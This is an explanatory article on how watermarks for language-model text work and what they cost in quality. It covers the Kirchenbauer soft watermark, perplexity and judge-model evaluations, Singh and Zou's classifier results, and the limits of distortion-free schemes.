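# Singh and Zou on what watermarking costs the quality of language-model text

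## How a text watermark works and how its cost was first measured

A text watermark is a statistical pattern in a language model's choice of words. Readers are not supposed to notice it, but a detector with the right key or rule can use it to check whether a passage probably came from that model. At many points in a text, several words would do about equally well, and the watermark favours some of them in a way that looks random to anyone without the key. The pattern needs no hidden characters or extra words, so any loss of quality for the reader must be in the wording or the content.

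Researchers disagree about how much watermarking harms text quality. *A Watermark for Large Language Models* (Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues, 2023) presented the best-known scheme and called its effect on quality negligible. In the same year, Karanpartap Singh and James Zou of Stanford reported that a language model prompted to compare texts preferred the unwatermarked ones about two times in three. *WaterSearch* (Lin, Shao and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar shift across the field, from early evaluations that relied on a measure called perplexity and suggested little harm to later ones that used judge models and practical tasks and found noticeable losses.

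Whether watermarking lowers the quality of text now matters to many readers. The EU's AI Act calls for providers to mark AI-generated text by methods that are "sufficiently reliable, interoperable, effective and robust". Souverain (2025) tries to turn that standard into measurable tests in *Watermarking Large Language Models in Europe*. Since 2 December 2026, the duty has also covered systems that were on the EU market before August, with fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, according to *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (Jarovsky, 2026). Google uses its SynthID watermark on text, and Anthropic applies a version of it to Claude's text worldwide (*How Claude's text watermark works*, Anthropic, 2026). Rijo (2026) reported in *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change* that OpenAI planned in October to start marking ChatGPT and Codex text in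 the EU within weeks.

### From scores to a marked text

A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. It uses the prompt and the text so far to compute a score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary, which typically holds 50,000 tokens or more. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities by raising *e* to the power of each score and dividing each result by the sum of these powers over all tokens. The model then draws the next token at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats the process.

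The probabilities for the next token may be spread over many tokens or concentrated on one. In Anthropic's example, "overcast" and "grey" are both likely after "The weather today was cold and". After "2 + 2 =", there is usually one good continuation. Entropy measures this spread. A watermark needs entropy because it is a pattern in the choice of words, which requires more than one plausible word.

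The soft watermark of Kirchenbauer and colleagues steps in between the scores and the draw. For each new token the procedure is as follows:

1. Feed the preceding token into a hash function, which turns it into a fixed but random-looking number, and use that number to seed a random number generator.
2. With this generator, split the vocabulary into a "green" list and a "red" list. The green list contains a fixed fraction of all tokens, gamma (γ).
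3. Add a constant, delta (δ), to the score of every green token and leave the red scores alone.
4. Apply softmax to the altered scores and draw the next token.

A different preceding token gives a different split, so no word is green in every context. Variants hash several preceding tokens, or mix in a secret key so that outsiders cannot rebuild the lists. The same paper also describes a "hard" version that bans red tokens outright, even when the text needs one. For example, "Obama" almost always follows the token "Barack". If "Obama" is red, the hard rule makes the name impossible to write, while the soft rule only makes it less likely.

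To detect the mark, one needs neither the model nor the prompt. The detector repeats the hashing for each token of a text, rebuilds the lists and counts how many tokens are green. Someone who writes without knowledge of the rule will hit the green list about γ of the time. In a text of T tokens that makes γT green tokens on average, with a standard deviation of √(Tγ(1 − γ)). The test statistic is the z-score, the number of standard deviations by which the actual count exceeds this average:

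z = (green count − γT) / √(Tγ(1 − γ))

If γ = 0.25, an ordinary text of 200 tokens should contain about 50 green tokens, give or take 6. Kirchenbauer and colleagues often use a threshold of z = 4, which unmarked text should pass by chance about 3 times in 100,000. A 200-token text needs 75 green tokens to pass it. If the watermark raises the green share to 71%, the text has about 142 green tokens and a z-score of 15. Even short texts can give strong evidence. One sample in their paper has only 36 tokens, but 28 are green, compared with the 9 expected by chance. The probability of that happening by chance is about 6 in 100 trillion.

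### Strength and entropy

Adding δ to a token's score multiplies its weight by e^δ, and softmax then rescales the weights to sum to 1. If the green tokens had a total probability of g beforehand, they have g·e^δ / (g·e^δ + 1 − g) afterwards. The table applies this formula to two situations with γ = 0.25. In the open situation, many tokens are plausible and the green tokens have 25% of the probability, matching γ. In the constrained situation, a single token on the red list has a probability of 0.90, and the green tokens have a total probability of 0.025.

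| δ | Factor e^δ | Open choice: green share | Constrained choice: favoured red token | Constrained choice: green share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 25% | 0.90 | 2.5% |
| 2 | 7.4 | 71% | 0.78 | 16% |
| 4 | 55 | 95% | 0.38 | 58% |
| 8 | 2,981 | 99.9% | 0.01 | 99% |

When many words would fit, even a large δ need not do much harm at any single step, because about a quarter of the good words are on the green list. The setting matters more when the model strongly favours one token, such as "Obama", and that token is on the red list. At δ = 2 the model still produces "Obama" nearly four times in five, but at δ = 8 it almost always produces something else, drawn from tokens that it had given one chance in forty before the watermark was applied. With γ = 0.25, the favoured token falls on the red list three times in four. A single figure for the soft watermark's effect on quality therefore means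 little without the setting of δ and the kind of text.

A larger δ makes the watermark easier to detect. With γ = 0.25 and 200 tokens, Kirchenbauer and colleagues detected 72.9% of watermarked texts at δ = 1, 99.4% at δ = 2 and all of them at δ = 5. At that length there is little reason to go beyond 2. There is more reason to do so for shorter or more predictable texts, but a strong watermark does the most damage to predictable texts.

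"A Watermark for Large Language Models" quantifies the role of entropy with spike entropy, the sum over all tokens of p / (1 + mp), where p is a token's probability and m is a constant fixed by γ and δ. Spike entropy is small when one token dominates and grows as the probability spreads out. The paper proves that the expected number of green tokens in a text of T tokens is at least γe^δT / (1 + (e^δ − 1)γ) times the average spike entropy. In its experiments at γ = 0.5 and δ = 2, the average spike entropy was 0.807, which gives a lower bound of about 142 expected green tokens in 200. The actual mean was 159.5. The detection failures were mostly texts with little entropy. In one, the model reproduced a sports report almost word for word, with or without the watermark, and the watermarked copy had a z-score of −1.13.

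A distortion-free watermark leaves the model's probabilities as they are and changes only the source of the random draw. Kuditipudi, Thickstun and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Distortion-free Watermarks for Language Models*, define it as a scheme whose output, averaged over random keys, has exactly the distribution of the unwatermarked model. Suppose a model gives "grey" a probability of 0.6 and "overcast" 0.4. Ordinary sampling draws a fresh random number between 0 and 1 and writes "grey" if it is at most 0.6. The watermarked version takes the number from a secret sequence, and a detector with that sequence can check whether the words fit it more closely than chance would explain. Anthropic compares this to a board game in which the players replace the die with successive digits of pi. The moves are as random as before, but someone who knows pi can recognise the game. The soft watermark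 is not distortion-free, because it changes the probabilities themselves.

### Perplexity as the first yardstick

To measure what their tilt did to quality, Kirchenbauer and colleagues used perplexity. One gives a finished text to a language model, notes the probability that this model assigned to each token in view of the tokens before it, and takes the exponential of the average negative log-probability:

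perplexity = exp(−(1/T) · Σ ln p(token | preceding tokens))

If the scoring model gave every token a probability of one in five, the perplexity would be 5. A low value means that the text was easy to predict. Perplexity is easy to compute and needs no human readers. It is also directly relevant to the harm a watermark might do, because forcing an unlikely token into the text raises it.

The researchers had OPT-1.3B, an open model with 1.3 billion parameters, continue snippets of news-like web pages. They then used the larger OPT-2.7B to compute the perplexity of each continuation given its prompt, counting only the new tokens. For each combination of γ and δ, they generated about 500 sequences of about 200 tokens and plotted average perplexity against average z-score to show how much less predictable the text became as the watermark became easier to detect.

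"A Watermark for Large Language Models" claims in its abstract that the watermark has "negligible impact on text quality". The body of the paper qualifies this: a small green list with a large δ gives a very strong watermark even in short texts, but "creating a stronger watermark may distort generated text". The claim of negligible impact therefore applies to moderate settings.

They found the best trade-off with beam search, which carries several candidate continuations forward and keeps the most probable overall. Using eight candidates raised the z-score with almost no increase in perplexity. This result is only limited reassurance about quality, because beam search favors probable sequences, which have low perplexity more or less by definition.

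A theorem also limits how much the soft watermark can raise perplexity, but the limit is too loose to show that the harm is small, so the case for small harm rests on the measurements. The authors argue that the watermark does not change perplexity at the two extremes of entropy. If all tokens are equally likely, the random green list still yields a random token, and if one token has all the probability, adding δ to others changes nothing. Between these extremes, they proved that the expected negative log-probability of a token can grow by a factor of at most 1 + (e^δ − 1)γ. With γ = 0.25 and δ = 2, the factor is 2.6, which would allow perplexity to rise from 5 to about 65 if it applied at every token. At δ = 8, the factor is about 746.

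### What perplexity misses

Lower perplexity is treated as a sign of better text, but a text can also be easy to predict because it repeats itself. Some of the paper's own samples, all made with γ = 0.5 and δ = 2, are repetitive yet score among the best in the paper. One prompt consisted of photo captions from a ski resort. The unwatermarked continuation was an ordinary news paragraph about the opening of the season, with a perplexity of 4.58. The watermarked continuation repeated a single caption about a rider heading down a slope, and its perplexity was 1.18. After another prompt, a list of restaurant addresses, the watermarked text repeated "Haley's, 77" line after line, with a perplexity of 1.48. The unwatermarked text also looped, with a perplexity of 1.09.

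The soft watermark may even encourage such loops. The same preceding token always produces the same green list, so if the watermark boosts a pair of tokens once, it boosts that pair every time. Kuditipudi and colleagues found excessive repetition of certain tokens in text marked by hashing schemes of this kind, and reported that the bias is clearly noticeable for prompts such as a request for a list of 20 movies. If a watermark makes text repeat itself, average perplexity can fall while the text gets worse, which would hide part of the loss in quality that the measurement was supposed to find.

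Perplexity also doesn't measure whether a passage makes sense as a whole. It averages over single tokens, so a text that invents facts or strays from its subject can still score well if each next word is likely. In two pairs of passages that Kirchenbauer and colleagues print in the main part of their paper, as examples of a strong watermark without visible damage, the watermarked text has the *lower* perplexity: 1.93 against 3.15 for a passage about the Bee Gees, and 4.10 against 9.24 for one about Google's search tools. These lower scores don't show that the watermark improved the writing. Both Bee Gees passages are useless as biography, and their perplexities don't reflect this. The watermarked one credits the band with a 1990 album, "Spirits of the Century", that they never made, and the unmarked one credits them with "Don't Stop Believing", which was a hit for Journey.

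These are selected samples, and others show the opposite. Perplexity is higher with the watermark in all five of the highest-entropy texts, listed in the paper's appendix, with scores ranging from 10.33 against 8.77 to 13.66 against 1.12. So few texts cannot establish the average effect, but they make it hard to treat a difference of a few points, in either direction, as a difference in quality. The choice of scorer adds to the doubt because OPT-2.7B belongs to the same family as the model that wrote the texts, so a low score partly means that a text resembles what OPT models tend to write.

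One small test in the paper does not depend on perplexity. The authors put 50,000 trivia questions to two other models, FLAN-UL2 and BLOOMZ, and counted exact matches with the right answer. With the watermark at γ = 0.5 and δ = 2, FLAN-UL2 fell from 37.4% to 33.6% and BLOOMZ from 29.6% to 25.9%. The authors describe this as a drop of less than 4 points and as something of a worst case, since an answer of five to ten tokens leaves no room to change tokens harmlessly. That is fair, and nobody would choose to watermark trivia answers. But the drop is a tenth or more of the answers these models had been getting right, at a moderate setting, and the average z-score rose only to 0.4 for one model and 0.26 for the other, far too low to detect the watermark.

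## Comparisons by a judge model

Human readers notice faults that perplexity doesn't detect, but having people read thousands of texts is slow and expensive. Many researchers now use a judge model instead, which is a language model instructed to read whole texts and score them or pick the better one.

Singh and Zou (2023) applied this method to watermarked text in *New Evaluation Metrics Capture Quality Degradation due to LLM Watermarking*, posted as a preprint in December 2023, with a journal version in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* in 2024. They report in the abstract that watermarking lowers quality, "especially in degrading the coherence and depth of the response".

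### The two-in-three result

For the preprint, Singh and Zou collected 1,003 snippets of up to 50 words: 500 from news articles, 251 from Wikipedia and 252 from scientific abstracts. Llama-2-7B, an open model from Meta, continued each snippet twice, once without a watermark and once with the soft watermark at γ = 0.25 and δ = 4. GPT-3.5-Turbo, an OpenAI model, then received the two continuations in random order. It scored both from 1 to 5 on seven criteria, including coherence, depth, use of examples and accuracy, and named a winner or a tie. The random order matters because judge models can favour a text for its position.

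GPT-3.5-Turbo chose the unwatermarked text in 67.4% of pairs and the watermarked text in 25.5%, and called the remaining 7% ties. With about 1,000 pairs, the margin of error on the first figure is roughly 3 percentage points, so chance can't explain the gap. Watermarking hurt coherence, depth and use of examples most. On accuracy, the two texts tied in more than half of the pairs. These ties may be due more to the task than to the watermark, since most of what a model adds to a 50-word snippet is invented and the judge has little to check it against.

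A win rate measures how often one text beats the other, but not by how much. If every watermarked text contained one clumsy word and was otherwise just as good, a careful enough judge would reject it every time, though few readers would care. The 67.4% win rate therefore means that GPT-3.5-Turbo regularly found a difference at this setting, but the typical difference may have been small.

### How far to trust the judge

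Singh and Zou repeated the comparison on 200 samples with other models as judges, to see whether the result depended on the choice of judge. GPT-4, a stronger OpenAI model, preferred the unwatermarked text in 75% of cases. The GPT judges agreed with one another in over 71% of cases, while Llama-2 agreed with them in only about half.

Agreement of 71% is less impressive than it sounds, because two judges that favour unwatermarked text in 75% and 67% of pairs would agree on about 55% of them even if their choices were otherwise unrelated. Llama-2's agreement with the GPT models may therefore be no better than chance. The GPT judges lean towards unwatermarked text overall but often disagree on individual pairs, so the average is more trustworthy than any single verdict.

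The preprint's appendix gives an example of how unstable a single verdict can be. It prints the judge's answers about one pair of texts under two prompts. With the ranking prompt, the judge picks the unwatermarked text. With a simpler prompt, it picks "LLM A", which the caption identifies as the unwatermarked text. But the judge's reasons mention a homestead, an RV and a cash deal, which belong to the watermarked text as the paper prints it elsewhere. The caption seems to have the labels swapped, in which case the two prompts led to opposite verdicts. The main experiment is unlikely to have the same mix-up, because the judge would then have favoured watermarked text, and more clearly so as the watermark got stronger, which would be hard to explain.

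Random ordering addresses position bias, but judge models have other known biases. *Mark My Words* (2023), a benchmark of text watermarks, warns that they tend to favour long answers and text they generated themselves. In *WaterJudge* (2024), Molenda, Liusie and Gales list the second tendency, self-enhancement bias, among the limitations of their judge-based method.

GPT-3.5-Turbo wrote neither of the texts it compared for Singh and Zou, so self-enhancement in the strict sense doesn't apply, but a milder form might. A watermark pushes text away from the words a language model is most likely to produce. If a judge favors phrasing typical of language models, it will mark the text down for this shift alone, and its judgments will partly measure perplexity.

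A judge that prefers longer text could err in the other direction and rate the watermarked version too highly. Molenda and colleagues found that strong watermarks with a green list below 40% of the vocabulary made summaries much longer. The model ends a text by producing a special end marker, and when that marker is on the red list after a full stop, the model tends to keep writing.

### A strong setting

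A δ of 4 is well above what long texts normally need. Kirchenbauer and colleagues had already detected 99.4% of 200-token texts at δ = 2, and doubling δ distorts word choice considerably more.

Singh and Zou tested the soft watermark at strengths (δ) of 2, 4 and 8. At δ = 2, the judge model's comparisons showed little loss of quality. Its preference for unwatermarked text in two-thirds of pairs therefore applies to a strong version of the watermark. The experiment also gives some support to the inventors' claim that a moderate version does little harm.

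Settings above δ = 2 are still worth considering. The 99.4% figure comes from OPT-1.3B, an older and smaller model, and a watermark is harder to embed when a model's probabilities are more concentrated. Janas, Morawiecki and Pieprzyk (2026) observed this in *Look It Up*, using a scheme that hides a 24-bit message by favouring one half of the vocabulary or the other at each token. Even at δ = 6, the version of their scheme that best withstands editing recovered the full message from 99.4% of 127-token texts by the base model Mistral 7B, but from only 76.4% of those by the instruction-tuned version. Recovering a whole message is harder than detecting a watermark, but the comparison suggests that a setting that suits OPT may be too weak for a modern chat model or a short text.

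Singh and Zou use a judge model because, they say, perplexity "can mask important limitations in watermarking". The preprint doesn't test this claim directly, since it reports neither perplexity nor human ratings for the texts that GPT-3.5-Turbo compared. Perplexity might well have risen on those texts too. To show that perplexity misses a loss of quality, a study would have to apply perplexity and the judge to the same texts and compare both with a third measure of quality.

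### Perplexity and judging on the same texts

Molenda and colleagues made such a comparison using three watermarked systems. BART (0.4 billion parameters) and Zephyr (7.2 billion) summarised news articles, and mBART (0.6 billion) translated German sentences into English. The green lists ranged from 0.1% to 90% of the vocabulary, and δ ranged from 0.5 to 8. For each setting they used 1,024 articles or 3,072 sentences.

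Singh and Zou used FLAN-T5, a 3-billion-parameter model, as the judge and gave it the source text with the watermarked and unwatermarked versions. They took the probabilities that it gave to the two possible answers and rescaled them to sum to 1. They then repeated the comparison with the versions in the opposite order and averaged the results, which cancels any preference for the first or second position. For example, if the watermarked summary gets a probability of 0.75 in one order and 0.80 in the other, its score is 0.775. The quality score of a setting is the average over all texts, and 0.5 means that the judge shows no overall preference between the watermarked and unwatermarked versions.

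The next table gives results for BART from a check with three random seeds. The detection score is F0.5, which equals 1 when the detector makes no mistakes and penalises false alarms more than missed watermarks.

| Green-list share γ | δ | Detection score | Quality score (0.5 = parity) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 3 | 0.72–0.76 | 0.45–0.46 |
| 0.5 | 3 | 0.86–0.90 | 0.43–0.44 |
| 0.7 | 6 | 0.99 | 0.39–0.40 |
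| 0.4 | 6 | 1.00 | 0.33–0.35 |
| 0.2 | 9 | 1.00 | 0.15–0.16 |

Quality falls as detection improves, and once detection is perfect, a stronger watermark only lowers quality further. BART's summaries are usually just 60 to 80 tokens long, so δ = 3 isn't enough for reliable detection here.

The larger model, Zephyr, did much better. At γ = 0.5 and δ = 4, it scored 0.491, almost parity, with a detection score of 0.984. BART scored 0.450 with nearly the same detectability. Molenda and colleagues suggest that Zephyr, as the better language model, can adapt to the restrictions. A loss measured on one model therefore can't be assumed to hold for another.

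These quality scores are averages of FLAN-T5's probabilities, not win rates, so 0.491 is not comparable with Singh and Zou's 25.5%. Molenda and colleagues print several watermarked summaries of a report on the snooker player John Higgins. At γ = 0.7 and δ = 6, BART's summary is fluent but places his match at "the World Cup" instead of the World Championship. At γ = 0.1 and δ = 8, the name of his opponent, Kyren Wilson, becomes "KYRN WEIRD" and the summary ends in stray numbers, yet the average quality score at that setting was 0.336. FLAN-T5's probabilities stay fairly close to 0.5 even when many of the texts are probably unusable, so a drop from 0.50 to 0.45 may matter more than it seems.

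Molenda and colleagues tested which of the two measures of quality was more reliable by comparing each with UniEval, a model trained to assess summaries, and COMET, a model trained to assess translations. Earlier work had found that UniEval and COMET scores align well with human judgement. Molenda and colleagues used Spearman correlation, which is 1 when two measures rank all settings in the same order.

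| Measure | Correlation with UniEval (summaries) | Correlation with COMET (translations) |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 0.922 | 0.940 |
| Pairwise judging | 0.986 | 0.988 |

Pairwise judging did better than perplexity, though perplexity still put the settings in nearly the right order. The settings ranged from harmless to ruinous, which made the task easier for both measures, since almost any sensible measure will rank gibberish last. A provider has to choose among the milder settings, and a high correlation over the whole range is weak evidence that either measure can separate those. UniEval and COMET are also automatic, so the comparison shows agreement between models rather than agreement with readers.

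Perplexity had a clearer weakness when Molenda and colleagues compared different models. Settings that lowered the judge's scores for BART also tended to lower them for mBART, with a correlation of 0.927 between the two sets of scores. Perplexity showed no such consistent relationship. It may be good enough for ranking settings on one model, but it's a poor guide to whether a setting that works on one model will also work on another.

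### Judges that found little loss

*Mark My Words* tested the soft watermark on chat models and found that it can work without a perceivable loss of quality in ordinary language tasks, although code and multiple-choice answers suffered. The bias wasn't weak, with γ at 0.5 and δ at 5, or 2.5 at a temperature of 1. (Temperature sharpens the model's probabilities when it is below 1 and flattens them when it is above 1.) This study and Singh and Zou's differ in what they watermarked, how they measured quality and how they chose the setting, which may explain why their results seem to conflict.

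Chat models often concentrate nearly all of their probability on one token, which protects that token from the watermark's bias. Suppose the most likely token has a probability of 0.999 and is red, and half of the remaining probability belongs to green tokens. At δ = 5, the red token still has a probability of 0.93. With a starting probability of 0.90, it would fall to about 0.11. The watermark therefore does less damage where the model is very confident, but it also leaves less evidence there for a detector to find.

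The rating method is also less sensitive to small losses. *Mark My Words* had Llama 3 8B rate each text separately, whereas Singh and Zou had GPT-3.5-Turbo compare two texts directly. Two answers can both get a 4 out of 5 even if a judge that saw them side by side would nearly always prefer the same one. Lastly, *Mark My Words* searched for settings that lowered quality by at most 1% and then compared how well the watermarks worked within that limit. The small loss was therefore a condition of the search, and the benchmark showed that a detectable watermark can meet it. That result is compatible with a visible loss at the setting Singh and Zou used.

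In one recent experiment, the judge chose the watermarked text more often than the unwatermarked text. Janas and colleagues had Mistral 7B Instruct write product reviews and social media posts, then asked Gemma 4 31B, a Google model, which of two versions was more believable as human writing. At 127 tokens, it chose the watermarked version in 49.0% of pairs and the unwatermarked one in 39.7%. At 200 tokens, the shares were 53.7% and 43.4%. They attribute this to the strong bias of δ = 6, which they say made the phrasing slightly more varied and so less like typical AI output.

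This is weak evidence that watermarking is harmless. With only about 150 texts of each kind, chance alone could produce a gap of 10 points. The two versions also differed in how tokens were chosen. The unwatermarked texts used random sampling at a temperature of 0.6, while the watermarked ones always used the token with the highest score after the bias. And a review can be believable without being good, since human reviewers are often vague or clumsy. The judge most often criticized both versions for reading like generic marketing copy.

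In a separate test on Llama 2 7B, however, the same watermark raised median perplexity from 4.22 to 9.58. Janas and colleagues call the higher values moderate and consider perplexity unreliable for short texts. The two tests used different models and prompts, so they don't show that the judge and perplexity give conflicting results for the same texts.

In *MirrorMark*, Jiang, Kordi Boroujeny and colleagues (2026) evaluated the same watermarks with both a judge model and perplexity, and the results agreed. They tested two versions of a distortion-free scheme that hides a message in the random draw, one based on the sampling method of Google's SynthID and the other on a related method. OpenAI's GPT-4o scored continuations of news-like text by Llama-2-7B from 1 to 5 for coherence, clarity and naturalness. The average scores of the marked texts stayed within 0.05 to 0.10 of the unmarked ones,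 which Jiang and colleagues describe as a difference statistically indistinguishable from zero. Perplexity also changed little, from 7.28 without a watermark to 7.05 and 7.37 for the two versions with a 36-bit message. The detector caught at least 99% of the marked texts at a false-alarm rate of 1%.

Two older schemes that add a bias to token scores, MPAC and RSBH, got noticeably lower ratings from GPT-4o. Their perplexity also rose, to 9.20 for MPAC with a 36-bit message and 32.8 for RSBH with a 54-bit one. For these schemes, perplexity alone would have been enough to detect a loss of quality.

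MPAC and RSBH produced a larger share of distinct word pairs than unwatermarked text did (0.962 and 0.965 against 0.947), so a count of repeated phrases would have favoured them, contrary to the judge's scores. Janas and colleagues saw the same increase in their own watermarked texts and counted it in the watermark's favour. Jiang and colleagues attribute it to a bias that pushes the wording away from natural usage, since the schemes with the most varied wording also received the lowest scores from the judge.

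## Classifiers that separate watermarked from ordinary text

Singh and Zou's second test looks for any difference between watermarked and unwatermarked text, including differences that don't affect a judge model's verdict. They trained simple classifiers to label texts as watermarked or unwatermarked, without the key or any description of the watermark. If a classifier does better than chance on texts outside its training data, the two kinds of text differ in some way that is detectable without the key.

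In *New Evaluation Metrics Capture Quality Degradation due to LLM Watermarking*, Singh and Zou use OpenAI's text-embedding-ada-002 model to turn each text into an embedding, a list of 1,536 numbers that represents its content and style. The simpler of the two classifiers, logistic regression, multiplies each number by a weight, adds up the results and converts the sum into a probability that the text is watermarked. The other, a small neural network, passes the list through layers of 512, 256, 128 and 64 units and can pick up combinations that a weighted sum misses.

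The network has about 960,000 adjustable weights, and Singh and Zou had only 2,006 texts, two for each of 1,003 prompts. The network could easily memorise them all, so a good score on its training texts would not show that it could classify new ones. Singh and Zou therefore used five-fold cross-validation, splitting the texts into five parts, training on four, testing on the fifth, and repeating this until each part had served as the test. Each prompt supplied one watermarked and one ordinary text, so a text's subject does not indicate its label.

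### A weak signal from the soft watermark

With the soft watermark at γ = 0.25 and δ = 4, the network labelled 71% of texts correctly. Its AUC was 0.75, meaning it would score a random watermarked text above a random unwatermarked one 75% of the time. It missed 30.8% of the watermarked texts and wrongly flagged 30.4% of the unwatermarked ones. Accuracy was similar when Singh and Zou trained the network on one of their three collections and tested it on the other two. Logistic regression was only about 56% accurate, with a best result of 60% after training on the news texts.

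Even 56% is more than chance would explain with this many texts, but neither classifier would be much use as a detector. If 100 of 1,000 texts were watermarked, the network would flag about 69 of them and 274 of the 900 others, so four flags in five would be wrong. It could do better at detecting whether a source uses a watermark at all. If a classifier is right 70% of the time and its errors are independent, a majority vote over 25 texts from one source would be right about 98% of the time. But training it would require labelled examples of watermarked and ordinary text from the same model, which outsiders rarely have.

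For each experiment, Singh and Zou tried 54 combinations of learning rate, batch size and two other training settings to find the best one. They don't mention in the preprint a separate set of texts for choosing the settings. If they used the test texts, the accuracies are slightly too high. With about 2,000 texts, the best-scoring of 54 equally good settings would gain two or three percentage points by luck, far too little to explain the 71% accuracy.

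The classifiers' accuracy also rose with the strength of the watermark, δ. At δ = 2, they could barely tell the texts apart, although the watermark's own detector still worked. For a particularly strong watermark, their accuracy passed 90%. The preprint's abstract called current watermarks "detectable by even simple classifiers". The journal version of *New Evaluation Metrics Capture Quality Degradation due to LLM Watermarking* changed this to "moderately detectable", which fits the soft-watermark results better.

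Part of the signal may come from SelfHash, the variant of the soft watermark that Singh and Zou used. According to *Black-Box Detection of Language Model Watermarks* (Gloaguen, Jovanović and colleagues, 2025), the colour of a candidate token in SelfHash depends on its own hash value and on the smallest hash value among the candidate and the three tokens before it. When the candidate itself has the smallest value, the earlier tokens don't affect its colour. This is nearly always true of a token with a very low hash value, so it keeps the same colour, green or red, almost everywhere. A watermarked text will then use some words more often than usual and others less often, whatever its subject. A classifier could learn these patterns without the key, though they would change with a different key.

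### A difference need not be a loss

Watermarked text may differ from ordinary text in ways that don't matter to readers. A classifier can separate British from American spelling almost perfectly, even though neither is worse. Length may be one such difference, since Molenda and colleagues found that strong watermarks made summaries longer.

Total variation distance makes the relation between separability and quality exact. It is the largest gap between the probabilities that two sources assign to any set of texts. If a classifier has accuracy *a* on equal numbers of watermarked and ordinary texts, this distance is at least 2*a* − 1, or 0.42 for an accuracy of 71%. The average of any quality score between 0 and 1 can differ between the two sources by at most this distance. If even the best possible classifier could do no better than chance, the distance would be zero and quality would be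 the same. A large distance is compatible with a loss of quality, a gain or no change.

Singh and Zou also treat rising classifier accuracy as a sign of "more pronounced quality degradation", but classifier accuracy alone doesn't show that quality fell. For the soft watermark, the evidence of a loss of quality comes from the judge.

### The distortion-free watermark

Singh and Zou then applied both tests to the watermark of Kuditipudi and colleagues, which is supposed to leave the distribution of text unchanged. They used the version called EXP-edit. At each step, its key supplies a random number *u* between 0 and 1 for every token in the vocabulary, and the model writes the token with the smallest value of −ln(*u*)/*p*, where *p* is the token's probability. Suppose "grey" has a probability of 0.6 and "overcast" 0.4, and the key gives them 0.5 and 0.8. The values are 1.16 for "grey" and 0.56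 for "overcast", so the model writes "overcast". Over many random keys, this rule picks each token exactly as often as its probability requires. The detector looks for a stretch of the key in which the chosen tokens have unusually high numbers. ("Edit" refers to the detector's tolerance for inserted and deleted words.)

| Test | Soft watermark (δ = 4) | Distortion-free watermark |
|---|---|---|
| Judge chose the unwatermarked text | 67.4% | 67.5% |
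| Judge chose the watermarked text | 25.5% | 25.3% |
| Network accuracy | 71% | above 80% |
| Network AUC | 0.75 | 0.926 |
| Logistic regression accuracy | about 56% | near 75% |

The judge's verdicts were almost the same as for the soft watermark, but the classifiers did much better. The judge preferred the unwatermarked text 84% of the time for the scientific abstracts and, by implication, about 62% of the time for the news and Wikipedia texts together. Singh and Zou conclude that this watermark also perceptibly affects quality.

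### What the guarantee covers

Kuditipudi and colleagues prove that their scheme leaves the distribution of a whole text unchanged if the text is no longer than the key. This guarantee covers a single text, averaged over all the keys a provider might have drawn.

A provider generates many texts with one key. To avoid producing the same answer to a prompt every time, the method starts each text at a random point in the key and returns to the beginning when it reaches the end. Two texts that use overlapping stretches of the key share random numbers, so they are not independent. If each text has *m* tokens and the key has *n* steps, two given texts overlap with probability about 2*m*/*n* when the key is long. *T* texts form about *T*²/2 pairs, so the expected number of overlaps is about *mT*²/*n*. Kuditipudi and colleagues therefore require *n* to be much larger than *mT*² for the distortion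 over all *T* texts to be negligible.

Singh and Zou used a key of 256 steps for about 1,000 texts. If the texts were 200 tokens long, *mT*² would be about 200 million. Any two texts would share at least 144 steps, and each step would be used nearly 800 times.

Reuse on this scale can leave a pattern in the wording. If a word has a 10% chance at every step, its share of a large collection would settle at 10% with fresh random numbers. A fixed key of 256 steps would select it at about 26 of them, give or take 5, so its share would settle somewhere around 8% to 12%. Every word would have its own deviation, and a classifier could learn to use them together. All three collections used the same key, so a classifier that succeeds on a new collection may still be relying on these deviations. Training on texts from one key and testing on texts from another would show whether it is.

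Cai, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Better Statistical Understanding of Watermarking LLMs*, argue that "marginally distortion-free" would be a better name. They measure distortion by Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical and grows as they differ more. Averaged over keys, the distribution under EXP has zero divergence from the model's. But once the key and the starting point are fixed, the next token is fixed too. In the example above, the model would write "overcast" with probability 1 instead of 0.4, a divergence of ln(1/0.4), or 0.92. Another key might have selected "grey", with a divergence of 0.51. The divergence averages 0.67 over keys, which equals the entropy of the original choice, and Cai and colleagues show that this equality holds in general.

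The success of the classifiers is therefore compatible with the theorem.

### The judge's preference is harder to explain

Key reuse doesn't explain the judge's preference so easily. Averaged over keys, watermarked and unwatermarked texts have the same distribution if they are no longer than the key. A judge given one of each in random order should then choose each equally often, about 46% of the time if 7% of pairs are ties. Reusing a key makes the verdicts depend on one another, so the result for one key may differ from 46%, but it doesn't change the expected result.

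Singh and Zou used only one key, with the seed 42, and it may have been an unlucky one. But only an extremely unlucky key could produce a gap of 42 percentage points, because the same random numbers select different words in different contexts. Kuditipudi and colleagues report that they noticed no effect of the correlations between texts in practice.

Text length could also explain the preference, but only if many of the texts ran well past 256 tokens, or roughly 190 words. Beyond that point the key repeats and the guarantee no longer holds, though it would still cover the first 256 tokens. The preprint doesn't give the lengths of the texts.

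The most likely explanation is that the two kinds of text came from different generation procedures, though this is an inference. Many programs lower the temperature or exclude the least likely tokens by default. If only the unwatermarked texts were generated this way, the watermarked ones would contain more odd words for reasons unrelated to the key. The preprint doesn't state the sampling settings for either kind, but it reports that watermarked generation took 15 to 20 times as long on the same hardware, which suggests that it used separate code.

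An example in the preprint's appendix suggests a second difference, which is that the model may have had to keep writing watermarked text past its natural end. The prompt is an advertisement for land in North Carolina. The distortion-free continuation describes the property, urges the reader to call today, and then turns abruptly to Scott Morrison, the former Australian prime minister, sitting in his office in a sky blue shirt. The unwatermarked continuation ends neatly with directions to the property. The procedure published by Kuditipudi and colleagues writes a fixed number of tokens and has no step for stopping early. If many texts ran on like this, the judge would mark them down for coherence, and low coherence was already among the main faults it identified. Even logistic regression might detect the change of subject. One example can't show how common the problem was. A fair control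 would generate the unwatermarked text with the same program, using fresh random numbers in place of the key.

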